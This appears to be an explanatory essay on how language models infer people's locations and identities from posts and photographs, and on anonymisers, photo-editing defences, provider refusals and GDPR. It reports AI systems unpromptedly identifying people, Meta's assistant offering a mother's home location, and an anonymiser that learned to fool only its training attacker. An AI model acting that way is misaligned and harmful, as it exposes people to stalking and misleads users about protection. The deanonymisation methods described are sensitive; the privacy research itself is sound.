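People who remove geotags can also take place names out of the text. In 2023, Staab and colleagues used a commercial Microsoft tool to find every place, address, person, organisation, event, date, age, number and sum of money it could detect in Reddit users' text, and replaced them with asterisks. When they asked GPT-4 to infer the users' attributes again, its accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%.

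The tool looks for expressions that name something, but many clues don't name anything. It would probably miss "hook turn", the phrase that pointed to Melbourne. In another invented comment, the writer remembers walking over after final exams to see the "left shark" live. The left shark was a dancer in the 2015 Super Bowl halftime show, so the writer probably lived in Glendale, where the game took place.

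The results by difficulty fit this explanation. For the five attributes that the tool could mask, including location, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% when the author had stated the attribute outright, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% when a reader had to reason from clues. When a reader would usually have to look something up, accuracy fell from 84.2% to 52.6%, a larger drop than for clues, probably because the tool had removed the name of the local event or drink. In the hardest category it fell from 69.2% to 61.5%, but that category seems to contain only 13 answers, so the drop is a single answer.

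A later test suggests that the 55% overstates the risk of exposing people's homes. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) used the shorter profiles from the same Reddit data and reported accuracy separately for countries, states and cities. After masking, GPT-4 was right about 59.2% of countries but only 14.3% of states and 24.6% of cities. If the earlier answers were similar, much of the 55% came from countries, which a model can often guess because so many Reddit users are American. Still, GPT-4 should not be able to identify almost a quarter of the cities after a tool has supposedly removed every place name.

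### Rewriting the text instead

The same paper describes a better anonymiser that uses two language models. The first acts as the attacker, inferring what it can about the author from a text and explaining its reasoning. The second rewrites the passages that made those inferences possible. They repeat the process until the attacker can infer nothing or they reach a set number of rounds.

With GPT-4 as both attacker and rewriter, three rounds of rewriting lowered the attacker's accuracy to 1.3% on cities and zero on states, though it still got 46.1% of countries right. GPT-4 hid more in two rounds when it was given the attacker's reasons for its guesses than in five rounds without them.

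Fifty people rated how well samples of the rewritten texts kept their original meaning. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.79 after one round of rewriting and 0.67 after three. Texts masked by the Microsoft tool scored only 0.47, because asterisks make a short, informal comment hard to follow. Rewriting protected privacy better than masking and kept more of the meaning, but each further round lost some of that meaning. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) reports the same trade-off for several commercial models. Its stricter settings made inference less accurate but also made the text gradually less useful.

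People who use an anonymiser like this normally have to send their private text to the company that runs the model. In *GRASP*, Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh (2026) trained a small model that anonymises text entirely on the user's own computer. They compared it with larger models on invented comments, including a harder set in which the personal details are in the context. The table shows how often an attacking model still inferred the location, and how much of the meaning remained, as rated by a judge model.

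| Anonymiser | Location inferred | Meaning kept | Location inferred (hard set) | Meaning kept (hard set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 1.00 | 89.1% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's masking tool | 36.2% | 0.94 | 79.6% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.7% | 0.75 | 21.9% | 0.72 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.0% | 0.76 | 21.7% | 0.68 |
| GRASP, best balance | 5.0% | 0.61 | 21.2% | 0.48 |
| GRASP, most private | 5.0% | 0.42 | 20.9% | 0.36 |

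All the language models hid far more locations than the masking tool did. GRASP's main advantage is on other attributes, such as age and education. On the hard set, it hid only slightly more locations than Gemini did and lost much more of the text's meaning. Someone who only wants to hide where they live would gain little from the extra rewriting, but might accept it to keep the text on their own machine.

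An anonymiser can appear to work without removing anything. When Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh penalised their model only for letting an attacker guess correctly, it learned to disguise clues just enough to mislead the attacker it trained against. A stronger attacker recovered many of those clues. The researchers therefore penalised the model whenever the attacker made a confident guess, right or wrong, but they still warn users that the output does not guarantee anonymity.

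These attackers had no web access, and a search engine can make a leftover detail much more revealing. For *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) wrote 822 invented interviews based on public information about real people, then tested whether models could name the person behind each one. Masking names made little difference in a sample of interviews whose subjects were identifiable, and at least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones halved the average accuracy, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors.

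Wen and Li tested whether people could be identified, not whether they could be located, and they chose people who had introduced themselves on Reddit with links to their own websites. Most people are presumably harder to identify. Better defences are also possible. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) describes an anonymiser that masks revealing passages, writes replacements, and checks them against a simulated attacker. Against agents with web search, it allowed fewer identifications than any comparable method they tried, and it kept more useful detail than an earlier anonymiser at a similar level of privacy.

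### Editing photographs

Removing the clues from photographs is even less effective than it sounds. In *Not Where You Think*, Shi and colleagues measured how closely models can locate 525 ordinary outdoor pictures. They also built GeoShift, a defence meant to make a picture suggest a different location.

GeoShift first lists the features it should leave alone, such as climate, terrain and how built-up the area is. It then picks a false location where these features would look normal and edits a few small details to match, on average about three per picture. In one example, it made a San Diego harbour look like Sydney by changing a ship's name, two pieces of text and a flag, and adding a faint watermark with a false place and date.

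The table compares GeoShift with simpler defences. The attacker in each case was GPT-5-mini, using the researchers' own procedure for locating pictures.

| Defence | Within 1 km | Within 25 km |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 48.4% |
| Watermark with a false location | 15.6% | 43.6% |
| Removing the clues | 10.9% | 44.0% |
| Letting an image model edit freely towards a false location | 9.5% | 33.9% |
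| GeoShift | 2.5% | 9.1% |

Removing the clues cut the share of pictures located to within a kilometre by about a third but hardly affected the share located to within 25 kilometres. An editor can paint over a sign that reveals the street and keep the picture useful, but painting over the landscape that reveals the region would make it useless. Free editing did somewhat better, but it changed the pictures far more than GeoShift did.

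GeoShift also worked against the stronger attacker, Gemini 3 Flash. The share of pictures located to within a kilometre fell from 25.7% to 3.8%, and the median error rose from 9 kilometres to 1,156. When Gemini was allowed three guesses, at least one was within a kilometre for 9.0% of the edited pictures. In 65% of GeoShift's remaining failures, the attacking model detected that the clues conflicted and rejected the false ones. In the rest, the picture contained something too distinctive to edit away.

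Protecting a picture takes about half a minute and costs six or seven cents. The bigger drawback is that the picture then contains false details, which many people won't want in a record of their own lives. The false location is also a real place, so if a stalker believes it, someone who lives there could be harmed.

A real account would also be a harder test of the defence, because the attacker in this test saw one picture at a time, without a caption or any other posts. If Ines's protected photograph points to one city and her text names another, a model that reads both has good reason to distrust the picture. Shi and colleagues note the same problem with several pictures of one place, because separate edits may point to different cities. They suggest giving all pictures of one place the same false target, but they haven't tested this.

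### How well people foresee what a model can infer

Most people will check a post by rereading it rather than running it through an anonymiser, so it matters how well they judge whether it gives too much away. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 240 people in the United States. Each participant read four invented comments, each revealing one of eight attributes, and rated how likely a model was to infer each attribute.

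On average, the participants recognised the exposed attribute 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location, at 67%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. People therefore seem much better at noticing when they reveal where they live than when they reveal what they do. This suggests that they may also miss clues to their workplace, although an occupation alone doesn't identify one. How often participants used chatbots made no clear difference to their scores.

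Wang and colleagues then told the participants which attribute the comment exposed and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it without changing the meaning. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of the comments when given a similar instruction. Rescriber, a tool designed to remove explicit personal information, succeeded with at most 24% of the comments in which it detected such information.

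One comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz, a former royal palace. ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace", but a model could still infer Munich because few famous palaces have that ghost story. A participant hid the location better by changing the palace to a local ghost story spot and the monarch to a man, and by cutting the word "ornate". Hiding a place can require changing every detail that narrows it down, not only its name.

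In a sample of 124 rewrites by participants, 60% used paraphrasing, which worked in 37% of those cases. Replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67%. The researchers deliberately picked about as many successes as failures, so these rates are useful for comparing the strategies but too high as estimates of how often each one works.

The participants also worked under unusually good conditions. They knew the study was about privacy, saw one short comment at a time, and learned exactly what to hide. Someone reviewing 800 old posts has to notice when two of them, such as a remark from March and a photograph from October, together reveal their street.

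### Tools that show people their own exposure

A program could do that checking. For coordinates, it would only need to draw a user's clusters on a map and mark the likely home. For text, the half of an anonymiser that infers personal details already produces the information a user needs, which is a guess and the words that led to it. Staab and colleagues suggest showing users these inferences so they can decide whether a text is safe enough. Shi and colleagues propose a tool that only warns about risky photographs and leaves the decision to the user.

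A warning avoids the main drawback of automatic rewriting, because the author decides what to remove. Ines might delete the name of her tram stop but keep the photograph of her cat on the windowsill. For an old account, the tool should examine all the posts together, because checking them one by one would miss information that they reveal only in combination.

A tool that shows Ines where a stranger would think she lives can also show a stranger, unless it first makes users prove that the account is theirs. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh acknowledge that GRASP, which had to learn to infer personal attributes in order to hide them, can also be used to profile people, though they note that publicly available models are already better at inferring them.

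Even if the tool finds nothing, a stronger model than the one it uses may find something next year, perhaps in a copy of the posts that the author can no longer edit.

### Limits set by model providers

A mother posted a video of herself singing in the car with one of her daughters, and in September 2026 Meta's assistant suggested a question about who the child was. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* that the answer named both of her daughters. The answer seems to have drawn on years of posts, mostly by grandparents and other relatives.

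The assistant then offered to say where the mother lived. According to Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026), she said that the video had no location attached and that the assistant had combined old posts about places she had lived with newer information. Meta replied that its answers use only information the user can already see, that she should not have received these prompts, and that it had fixed the problem.

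If her account is right, removing the geotag from the video gave no protection, and editing her own posts would not have solved the problem, because relatives had written many of the other posts. But the reports don't establish how exact the location was. The assistant may also have used posts that only friends and family could see, so a stranger might have received a much vaguer answer.

Meta could fix this because it runs the assistant. A provider can also train its models to refuse to say where a person lives, though the clues remain in the posts. In 2023, models rarely did this. Staab and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 2 models refused none of their requests to infer personal attributes, while Anthropic's models refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Even Google's figure is weak evidence of privacy protection, because many of those refusals concerned comments on sensitive subjects such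 as domestic violence, which may have triggered a different filter.

By 2026, the main providers' first defence against requests to locate photographs was to refuse them, according to *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026). But in its tests, over 94% of the refusals still described the visual clues to the location in detail and left out only the final answer. Those clues may be enough for someone who knows the area or has a map to find the place.

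Wen and Li found a similar gap when they gave models standing instructions to protect people's privacy. The instructions cut the share of interviews in which the models named the right person from 75.1% to 21.6%, more than any other defence they tried. But of the answers that withheld the name, 37% came after the model had already retrieved it during its search, and 58% still described the details that set the person apart. A model could similarly withhold a home address but still list the tram, the bakery and the market.

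Refusals also depend on the model recognising a harmful request. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, found that agents sometimes identified people during harmless tasks without being asked. Meta's assistant did something comparable when it proposed the questions itself.

No provider can enforce a refusal on a model that people run on their own computers. Two of the five strongest systems in Wen and Li's test, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were open-weight models, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and modify. Thees and colleagues expect local models to handle much of their own procedure too, which would leave providers without usage records to check for abuse. Refusals can therefore deter a casual user of a commercial chatbot, but a determined stalker with some technical skill could run an open-weight model instead.

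### Whether identification is "reasonably likely"

Agents that are cheap to run may also change what the law counts as anonymous. The GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, applies to information about an identifiable person. Under Recital 26, in the law's preamble, a person is identifiable if someone is reasonably likely to use the available means to identify them, given factors such as cost, time and the available technology.

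Companies that sell phone location data often remove the names and call the data anonymised. Thees and colleagues argue that this relied on "de facto anonymity", meaning that identification was possible but took a skilled analyst so long that few people would attempt it. An agent that does the work in minutes for a couple of dollars weakens that protection considerably.

Their experiment supports the argument but doesn't settle it, because the simulated data made labelling easy and the saving over a human analyst is unknown. But the legal test is whether identification is reasonably likely, not certain, so a method that identifies even one person in ten for a few dollars each would be hard to dismiss.

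The better evidence on posts without coordinates comes from Lermen and colleagues, whose agent named about two thirds of a group of Hacker News users from their writing. These people were probably easier to identify than most. Still, an organisation that strips the usernames and geotags from a collection of posts but keeps the text can no longer assume that the posts are anonymous. A collection that seemed anonymous when it was published in 2019, when identifying each author would have taken hours of skilled work, might no longer be anonymous in 2026, and the organisation can't recall the copies that other people have made.
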